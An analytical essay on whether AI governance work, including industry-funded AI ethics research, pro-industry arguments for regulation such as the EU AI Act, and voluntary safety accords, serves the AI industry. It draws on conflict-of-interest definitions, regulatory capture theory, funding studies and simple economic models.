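# Does AI governance work serve the AI industry? Field-building, pro-industry arguments for regulation, and conflicts of interest

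## What the critique claims, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and research meant to steer how companies build AI and how everyone else uses it. Critics say much of this work helps the industry it ought to restrain. They say it trains the industry's staff, reassures its customers and is partly funded by its wealth. A related charge is that advocates who promote regulation as good for business abandon its purpose. The critics have little else in common. Some are academics on the left, some want less regulation of any kind, and some work on AI safety themselves.

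The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a fair example of what they have in mind. Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the one-page voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. Its terms include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

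Outside audits might catch dangerous models, and people in AI governance have wanted them for years. Audits are also useful to the companies because they can help sell safe models, and company leaders were open about this benefit at the signing. "Safety is how trust is earned," said Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

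Field-building means deliberately growing a field by funding, training, recruiting and connecting the people in it. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, use the term for their own efforts. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* page describes interventions for growing and shaping AI safety "as an intellectual community". *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces four mechanisms used in practice: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A person who enters the field in one of these ways may end up working at a regulator, a charity or an AI company.

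Pro-industry framing means arguing for regulation on the ground that it will help the regulated industry grow. Huang's remark is a short example, applied to voluntary controls. A longer one is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that builds on a scientific report backed by 33 governments. The agenda recommends a trusted ecosystem partly because trust gives "maximal space for innovation" and avoids a backlash.

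### Three claims that critics run together

The critique contains at least three separate claims, and the auditors help to pull them apart.

The framing claim is that promoting regulation as good for the industry changes the aim of regulation. If an advocate wins support for a rule by promising that it will help the industry, legislators learn to judge the next rule by the same standard. Advocates then have no argument ready for a rule that protects people but hurts the industry. Similarly, auditors hired to earn the public's trust might come to think they had failed if they published alarming findings. To support this claim, a critic would need cases where someone weakened a rule because it no longer served growth, and where the earlier pro-industry argument made that easier.

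The influence claim is that money and close relationships bias judgment. For example, each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it, and the auditor will want the contract renewed the next year. This worry is about particular people and organisations, and changing who pays or who chooses should reduce it.

The growth claim is that governance work helps the industry grow, whatever anyone intends. Even when an auditor is honest, competent and on a public salary, a clean report reassures buyers, insurers and investors. This effect doesn't depend on bad judgment, so no rule about payment or disclosure would change it.

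A critic can hold any one of these claims without the others. Each calls for different evidence, and much of the public argument goes wrong by overlooking this. For example, the fact that a safety charity's main donor holds shares in an AI company is relevant to the influence claim, but almost irrelevant to whether the charity's work makes the industry bigger.

### The growth claim at full length: safety and regulation as decoys

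The fullest academic statement of the growth claim is in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), by Vertesi, boyd and two other scholars of technology and society. They use "the Project of AI" to mean the effort of financiers and large companies to assemble money, chips, data centres and relationships into a durable network of power. They call a topic a decoy if it draws attention away from that effort while recruiting the people who attend to the topic. They say this happens "intentional or not", and that well-meaning critics built some of the decoys. They list five decoys: what AI really is, whether its advance is inevitable, how it will disrupt jobs, safety, and regulation.

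The safety decoy argument starts from the ambiguity of "AI safety". Many researchers use the phrase to mean that systems work reliably, do no harm and reflect social values. Many leaders of AI companies tie it to existential risk, the possibility that a future superhuman system destroys humanity. They also treat such a system as inevitable, so they reason that somebody responsible should build it, and they present their companies as best placed to manage the danger. The companies sponsor conferences and technical research, which reassures worried people and creates a market for products sold as safe. Meanwhile they go on building, and few people ask who owns and finances all this. On this account, safety work is one way the industry gathers the knowledge and capital it needs.

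The regulatory decoy has a different history. For decades technology executives told Congress that regulation harmed innovation, and their critics came to see regulation as the obvious remedy. Then in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues do not see the request as a sincere commitment to public authority. They compare it with the conduct of railroad owners in an earlier century, who saw that a law written with an industry's help can protect established firms against newcomers. They also argue that a law regulating AI as a product assumes that companies can fix complex social harms through better design, and that such a law often leaves companies to assess their own systems. Their main example is the European Union's AI Act. In their account, critics count such a law as a victory even though it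 strengthens the position of the largest firms.

They do not reject all regulation. They make a partial exception for the EU's Digital Markets Act, which singles out very large companies as "gatekeepers" and regulates how those companies deal with other firms. They would also accept higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to tax loopholes that let investors hoard wealth.

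### What could count against the decoys

The weakness of the argument is that it can explain nearly any observation. It treats a company's request for regulation as a regulatory decoy, and Vertesi and colleagues note that a company fighting regulation also benefits from involvement in "de-regulatory" processes. Critics and outside challengers, such as open-source developers, may also end up strengthening the network. The article is a work of theory with illustrations, and it doesn't compare cases with and without safety work or regulation. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether governance work added to the industry's growth or merely happened alongside it.

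Part of the critique is that talk of existential risk misdirects people. If so, those who hear it should worry less about the harms AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this prediction in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

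The catastrophe headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants generally rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

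This is decent evidence against the popular version of the worry, at least for members of the public who see a handful of headlines. It has little bearing on the argument of Vertesi and colleagues, who think that attention to biased algorithms also strengthens the Project of AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, but concern about the power of AI companies was not among them. They also did not select participants for being legislators, funders or researchers, whose attention probably matters more.

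A better test would compare the effects of rules about products with those of rules about gatekeepers. If only product rules entrench large firms, the market share and financing of the largest developers should move differently after each kind of rule. A product-safety law that reduced the leading companies' sales, or let smaller rivals catch up, would count against the theory. Vertesi and colleagues do not make this comparison, and for now the strong form of the growth claim, that governance work does more to enable the industry than to restrain it, is a conjecture.

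The weak form of the critique, that safety work does the industry some good, is very likely true but not much of an accusation. The Singapore Consensus cites Boeing and Airbus, competitors that share information on aviation safety because both gain from it. Safer aircraft surely help airlines sell tickets, and few passengers would criticize safety engineers for that. The criticism is serious only if the work benefits industry by leaving the public with less protection than it would otherwise have had.

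### Conflict of interest as a risk

The influence claim rests on a better-developed idea, conflict of interest, whose standard definition comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined it for doctors in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). As quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), the definition covers conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on this work and made risk part of the definition. Under the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a professional has a conflict as soon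 as circumstances create a risk of such undue influence.

So a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone. The committee stresses that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation and implies nothing about the person's character. An auditor can be scrupulous, and right that the money would never affect them, and still have a conflict.

The committee argues against trying to judge a person's motives, because outsiders can seldom establish them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Checking the work has limits too, since most people who depend on a professional judgment cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on several sides, so a bias would leave no trace. Social science research suggests that small gifts can sway decisions, and that the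 recipient may not notice.

Secondary interests are mostly legitimate and include career advancement, recognition and favours to friends as well as money. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee does not assume that it corrupts more than other interests do. That matters for AI governance, where the rewards are often a job or a reputation. The committee acknowledges that how much influence is "undue" is a matter of judgment and depends on the context.

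People can apply the idea of a conflict of interest too broadly. Thompson and a colleague, Archon Fung, describe an economist who was barred from work on federal student loan policy because she still owed money on her own student loans, as tens of millions of Americans do. In an account from Harvard's Ash Center, they argue that overzealous rules like this can discredit legitimate ones and keep capable people out of public service.

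Under this definition, a conflict of interest requires someone whose judgment should serve a primary interest, and a secondary interest that might distort that judgment. An advocate who sincerely argues that regulation will help the industry does not have a conflict of interest merely because they make that argument. The growth claim does not involve a conflict of interest.

### Capture, dual mandates, and bootleggers

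Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new trunk carrier start up since its creation in 1938. The article is the usual starting point for work on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. His "as a rule" was too strong, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists this overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

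Later writers narrowed the term. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak uses a definition under which capture happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This excludes regulation that only happens to suit an industry and regulation that serves both the industry and the public.

Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for a softer route to the same result, in which regulators come to favour an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. His examples come from American banking before and after the 2008 crisis. In 2010, when staff from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive mistook someone present for a member of the bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regulator. Kwak acknowledges that cultural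 capture is hard to demonstrate, since there are always several explanations for why a person believes something. He conceded the problem completely in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The idea is a reason to look at careers and friendships as well as payments, but it cannot show by itself that any given decision was wrong.

A body has a dual mandate when it has a legal or official duty both to promote an industry and to oversee it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a dual mandate to promote civilian nuclear power and license the reactors until Congress broke it up in 1974, and several government bodies for AI have similar mandates. Strictly, this is closer to what the Institute of Medicine committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict and nobody can say in advance which should take priority. The committee's example is a doctor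 who must keep a patient's confidence when the patient has a contagious disease and may infect someone else.

The last term comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Bruce Yandle wrote in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. Neither group has to deceive the other, or even speak to it. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

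The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers argument to AI. In its version, safety advocates are the Baptists, and large developers are the bootleggers, who gain when compliance costs burden smaller rivals. The institute grants that many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere but says the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly. This is nearly the same argument as the regulatory decoy, made from the opposite political side. Vertesi and colleagues want antitrust enforcement and heavier taxes on capital, while R Street wants fewer public rules and more private governance, with competing firms that certify AI systems and lose business if their certifications prove unreliable. It offers credit-rating agencies as a model. Those agencies took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and before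 2008 they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

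## AI ethics paid for by technology companies, 2016 to 2021

Technology companies paid for outside advice on the ethics of their products years before they agreed to hire auditors. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies, universities and charities try to agree on good practice. Apple soon joined. Fortune (2016) reported that the group did not intend to lobby governments. An Amazon director hoped it would "improve customer trust and benefit society".

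Universities then received funding for work on AI ethics. From 2017 the MIT Media Lab and a Harvard research centre were the lead institutions for a $27 million AI ethics fund, and two technology investors provided most of the money. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for a new ethics institute. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, stressed that the institute would be independent but said Facebook would "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals". Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist in charge, defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*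 (2019). He said he had it in writing that he could spend the money on any research he liked. He planned to hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, so that he would be under less pressure to please Facebook to get the grant renewed. No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation this way if the research made algorithms fairer or safer.

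These are sensible precautions, but outsiders could not verify them. In July 2019 the Bavarian government assured the state parliament that Facebook could not influence the research. It was relying on the university's word, because its science ministry did not have the contract. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen and a critic of the deal, later reported that the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint a different director, a term Facebook's announcement had left out. Such a term would give Facebook a say in who chose the projects, even if it never interfered in the projects themselves.

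### The charge that ethics kept the law away

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, published *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* in The Intercept. Ochigame argued that the new field served a lobbying strategy in which companies accepted voluntary principles and mild laws requiring technical adjustments, but opposed laws that banned or tightly restricted a product. Talk of "fairness", in this account, kept the discussion on adjustments. For instance, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require facial recognition to be tested for bias, while San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans on the technology. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Union's expert group on AI, had made a similar accusation in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*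 (Times Higher Education, April 2019).

Ochigame's main example is a California bill that would have replaced cash bail with wider use of risk assessment tools, algorithms that help courts decide whom to jail before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use the tools at all. They objected that the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve, and they urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to quit the Partnership. Ito stayed but complained to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say". According to Ochigame, Ito also discussed with Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man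 responded to requests for comment.

This is good evidence of what a few well-placed people thought in private. The essay has much less evidence for Ochigame's larger claim, which is about what companies intended and what legislators would otherwise have done. The best evidence of intention is an interview with Cynthia Dwork, a founder of research on algorithmic fairness. She recalled that Microsoft managers encouraged her work because it would pay to offer an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes that Dwork's own motives were honest. Even at its height, the ethics boom did not stop four cities from banning facial recognition.

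The California example also fits the argument poorly. The Partnership released its finished report in April 2019 with a statement headed *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), and the report is fairly harsh. In its summary, the Partnership on AI describes "serious shortcomings" in the tools and lists ten requirements, largely unfulfilled, that courts and legislatures should address before using the tools further. It opposes detaining anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing, but does not call for a ban. Ochigame considers this a meek concession, and an easy one because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such tools. For the same reason, though, those companies had little to gain from weakening the report.

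Disagreement within the group is a better explanation. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group behind the report, recalled in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that its members could not agree on whether courts should ever use such tools. They therefore published a set of requirements they could agree on.

### Why Access Now left the Partnership

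The need for agreement caused more trouble over facial recognition, which several of the companies did sell. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. On joining, it had warned that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards as well. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and that it had found no change in the attitude of member companies. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar tools for mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

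Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry takes a long time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She pointed to a deepfake detection contest in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced some companies' internal practice, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

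Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while other members, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had led or supported bans. An organisation that seeks consensus among such members is unlikely to call for a ban, even if everyone argues in good faith and no money changes hands. So the resignation is only weak evidence that corporate money biased anyone's judgment, and better evidence that a group that wanted bans gave up more than it gained by being a member. One of Ochigame's colleagues had put this more sharply in an internal email, writing that the names of the ACLU and MIT served "a legitimating function" even though neither had any power in the Partnership.

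The Partnership on AI has rules to limit its funders' influence. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, primary corporate gifts go to general operations, so that companies do not gain undue influence over particular projects. Companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what a project finds. In a *Funding Disclosure* attached to one publication, the Partnership has also disclosed that Apple gives it money and had an employee on its board.

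These rules protect reasonably well against a company that wants a particular finding, but less well against funding dependence, meaning reliance on money whose amount or continuation depends on the party being judged. Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), and each member company contributes every year. If several of them left over a report, the Partnership would presumably have to cut staff, and its managers must know this even if no one mentions it.

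### The Grey Hoodie study

Ochigame wrote about one laboratory and its contacts. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how common financial ties were. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). They searched public information, mainly the professors' websites and CVs, for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI. They also recorded whether a company had paid for any of a professor's graduate education or ever employed them, even as an intern. If a website gave too little information, they marked the answer as unknown and left that professor out of the main percentages.

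| Professors | Direct funding from a listed company | Any financial tie, including past study or work |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 84% (125 of 148) |
| Working on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 88% (75 of 85) |
| At least one AI ethics paper, 2015 to 2020 | 58% (19 of 33) | 97% (32 of 33) |

The 97% figure covers 33 professors with an ethics paper and excludes another 16 whose ties were unknown. Of all 49, 39% were known to have direct funding and 65% to have a tie of any kind, which could be a single internship many years earlier.

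The comparison with other AI professors matters more. The two groups were equally likely to have received direct funding, and the gap on the wider measure is about three people. This suggests that companies were funding AI research in general rather than singling out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because they saw that the industry's general interest in AI might explain much of the result.

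They also found that ten of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie. Google sponsored FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, in each of its first three years. At NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every ethics workshop between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation to one of the companies, except for one workshop that featured heads of AI at big banks.

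The study's name alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco industry looked for scientists who might speak against limits on second-hand smoke. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with people who protect public health. They then paid for research through their own council, which spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. Abdalla and Abdalla see a parallel in the ethics grants and principles that technology companies announced as public opinion turned against them.

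The parallel with tobacco is suggestive at best. The evidence that damned the tobacco companies came from their own internal documents, which litigation made public and which showed why they had paid for research. No court has forced the release of comparable documents on AI ethics, and Abdalla and Abdalla state that they cannot prove intent. They also acknowledge choosing tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because early readers could not see how funding might sway research. That choice is a reason to give the analogy less weight.

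The study also cannot show that funding changed anyone's findings. Earlier researchers on tobacco had compared industry-sponsored events with events the industry did not sponsor, and found the sponsored ones skewed and of lower quality. Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties but did not check whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. They could hardly have done so on their wider measure, because only one professor in the ethics group was known to have no tie. They did establish that conflicts of interest were close to universal in this group, at least among professors whose finances they could trace. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it changed any paper's findings.

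### Critics on the payroll

One reply is that the same money and institutions also produced work that hurt the companies. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial systems, including Microsoft's, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst system misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while no system was wrong about more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. It is hard to call this research a decoy for the industry, although Ochigame might answer that a test for bias invites a technical fix.

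The critics also had links to technology money. Ochigame's group had access to money from technology investors, one of whom, Pierre Omidyar, also funds The Intercept. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google, so he would count as having a financial tie under his own study's definition.

Google later hired Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. In December 2020 it forced her out in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Google said she had resigned, which she denied. That month Reuters reported on leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla note that researchers working on certain topics first had to consult the company's policy and public relations teams.

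A company that wanted only flattering research would not have hired Gebru, whose best-known work had embarrassed its competitors. But Google seems to have stopped tolerating criticism once it concerned a technology central to its own plans. Trying to suppress the paper didn't work very well, because it still appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and the dispute made it far more famous.

The episode is better evidence about in-house ethics teams than about universities, because Google cannot dismiss a Berkeley professor who takes its grants. A professor who hopes for another grant may still choose a safer question, and nobody can count the critical papers that go unwritten for that reason.

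### Company ties since 2021

Technology company employees continued to help lead and advise the Partnership on AI. Apple's director of AI research chaired its board in 2025, according to the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025*. That October, the Partnership announced an advisory council to help keep its work independent and rigorous. Three of the council's 13 founding members worked for companies: Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The OpenAI member was Quiñonero Candela, who had announced the Munich gift on Facebook's behalf.

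*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) is a more serious example. It argued that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed company positions. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others included founders of the AI and data companies World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks and Anyscale. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", which it did not specify.

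Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a motive to look for undisclosed company ties. They identified none for the other 12 authors, and their finding doesn't make the article wrong. Still, a founder's stake in a company that regulation might affect is usually a much larger secondary interest than a research grant. Legislators cannot allow for an interest they don't know about, and the article could have listed the companies in one more sentence.

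## The European Union: regulation presented as a competitive advantage

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought together 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them was Thomas Metzinger, who later accused technology companies of funding ethics research to delay regulation. The guidelines, finished in spring 2019, set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, transparency and privacy, but no company had to follow them.

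The European Commission presented ethics as good business from the start. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that Europe's approach "aims at building a competitive advantage for European AI companies". Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for digital matters, called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019). American and Chinese companies had more money and consumer data, and the Commission hoped Europe could use its reputation for safe, high-quality products to sell AI.

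The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which set out options for a law, made the argument more fully. It had a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. It argued that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses and so "speed up the uptake of the technology", and that a single European law would spare companies from dealing with differing national schemes, such as Malta's voluntary certification system and a data ethics seal that Denmark was trying out.

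The patchwork argument is stronger than the trust argument, because a company that sells in 27 countries saves money if it has to satisfy only one set of rules. The Commission asserted that lack of trust was "a main factor" holding AI back, but cited no study.

Some AI governance researchers made a similar argument. In its response, *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) put the safety and rights of Europeans first. It added that trustworthy technology helps the European AI sector compete in the long run, because accidents and misuse could destroy the trust the industry needs.

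The promise eventually became part of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act's first stated aim is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI". Its second is to give people strong safeguards for their health, safety and fundamental rights.

The EU's treaties explain part of this wording. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The EU has no general power to legislate for fundamental rights, and in 2000 its highest court struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because the ban did too little for the market. Drafters of an AI law therefore had to present it as a market measure, but they did not have to promise that people would use more AI. A law based on Article 114 need not promote the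 product it regulates, as the EU's rules on cigarette packets show.

### How the "red lines" disappeared

Metzinger and a colleague, Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, originally had the task of defining "red lines" for the guidelines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, whatever the benefits. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, draws on interviews with members of the group and reports that the two men held several workshops and produced a list. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

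Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version, which instead describes "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl ran DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the final version as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group.

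Industry held 26 of the group's 52 seats. Companies employed 23 of those members, and the other three came from lobbying associations. Ten members came from consumer and civil rights organisations, and only four were specialists in ethics. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobbying association that also had a seat, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board.

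Metzinger's account is fairly credible, because Pachl supports it and she answered to a different constituency. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had helped Metzinger draft text that the group rejected, so he is hardly neutral. Metzinger also had an interest, because he represented some 800 European universities and wanted each to have a professorship in the ethics of AI. That might have biased his view of the guidelines, but it gives little reason to doubt that industry members wanted the term removed.

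At least one deletion followed pressure from academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and only a footnote survived. Metzinger's slides for a European Parliament panel show that the group was aiming for consensus (Metzinger, 2019). Like the Partnership on AI, it was unlikely to agree to ban a product that some of its members sold.

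In the same slides, Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. There is some evidence of delay. The expert group also had to recommend laws, but it suspended that work in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. Other groups kept asking for prohibitions, and Access Now urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines itself. The White Paper again disappointed some members of the expert group. Two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

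The Commission still went on to propose a law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the final version covers much of Metzinger and Bergmann's list. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military uses, and it gives the police exceptions that Metzinger would probably have opposed. But its rules are binding and carry fines, whereas the guidelines would have been voluntary however they were worded.

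Metzinger, the best-known critic of ethics washing, accepted the pro-industry case for regulation. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the story of trustworthy AI was really "about developing future markets", though he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. Two years later, in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he called the European idea "goldrichtig" (spot on), reasoning that if nobody could trust American or Chinese technology, trustworthiness might put Europe ahead again. He objected to the companies, which he thought treated ethical standards as a marketing strategy and dreaded binding law.

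### Why a compulsory test could help the companies that have to take it

The economic reasoning behind the Commission's promise goes back to George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which explains how bad used cars can drive good ones off the market. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that half of the AI products on the market are safe. A safe product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average value of 70. At that price, companies selling safe products lose 10 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers soon realise that only unsafe products remain, and the price falls to 40.

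Now suppose a regulator requires a test that costs 10 and catches every unsafe product. A safe product now costs 90 including the test and sells for 100, so the safe sellers come back. The table also shows what would happen if the test were voluntary and buyers trusted the result.

| Invented market | Products sold | Total sales | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50 unsafe, at 40 | 2,000 | 500 |
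| Compulsory test | 50 safe, at 100 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Voluntary test that buyers trust | 50 safe, at 100, and 50 unsafe, at 40 | 7,000 | 1,000 |

In this example, the compulsory test makes the industry two and a half times larger by sales, so the Commission's promise could be true. The test moves the profit from unsafe sellers to safe ones without raising the total, so the unsafe sellers have a strong reason to lobby against it.

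The voluntary test does even better commercially. Safe sellers would willingly pay for it, and buyers who want a cheap, risky product could still get one. So if the aim is to help the industry, this example supports trustworthy certificates but gives no reason to make them compulsory. One reason for compulsion is that unsafe products can hurt people who never bought them. If each unsafe product did 15 worth of damage to bystanders, the damage would exceed the 10 that the seller earned on the sale. Another reason is that buyers may not believe private certificates, and the record of the credit-rating agencies before 2008 suggests that they should be wary.

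The benefit also depends on the cost of the test and the share of products that are safe. If the test cost more than 20, the safe sellers would leave again. If more than two-thirds of the products were safe to begin with, the average value would be above 80, so the safe sellers would stay without the test, and it would mostly be an expense for them.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

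Different companies often handle different stages of building an AI product, and the effect of a rule depends on which company has to obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game with three players. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and a regulator sets the minimum level of safety that each company must reach.

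The regulator first announces the minimums. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so further improvements cost more and more. If the generalist's level is *b*, the final level is *s*, and the companies share revenue equally, the generalist earns *s*/2 − *b*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point the extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

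Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49 and requires nothing of the generalist. Safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because the generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway and can stop spending on safety altogether. With equal shares, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work for a profit of 0.0049, which is just enough to keep it from withdrawing.

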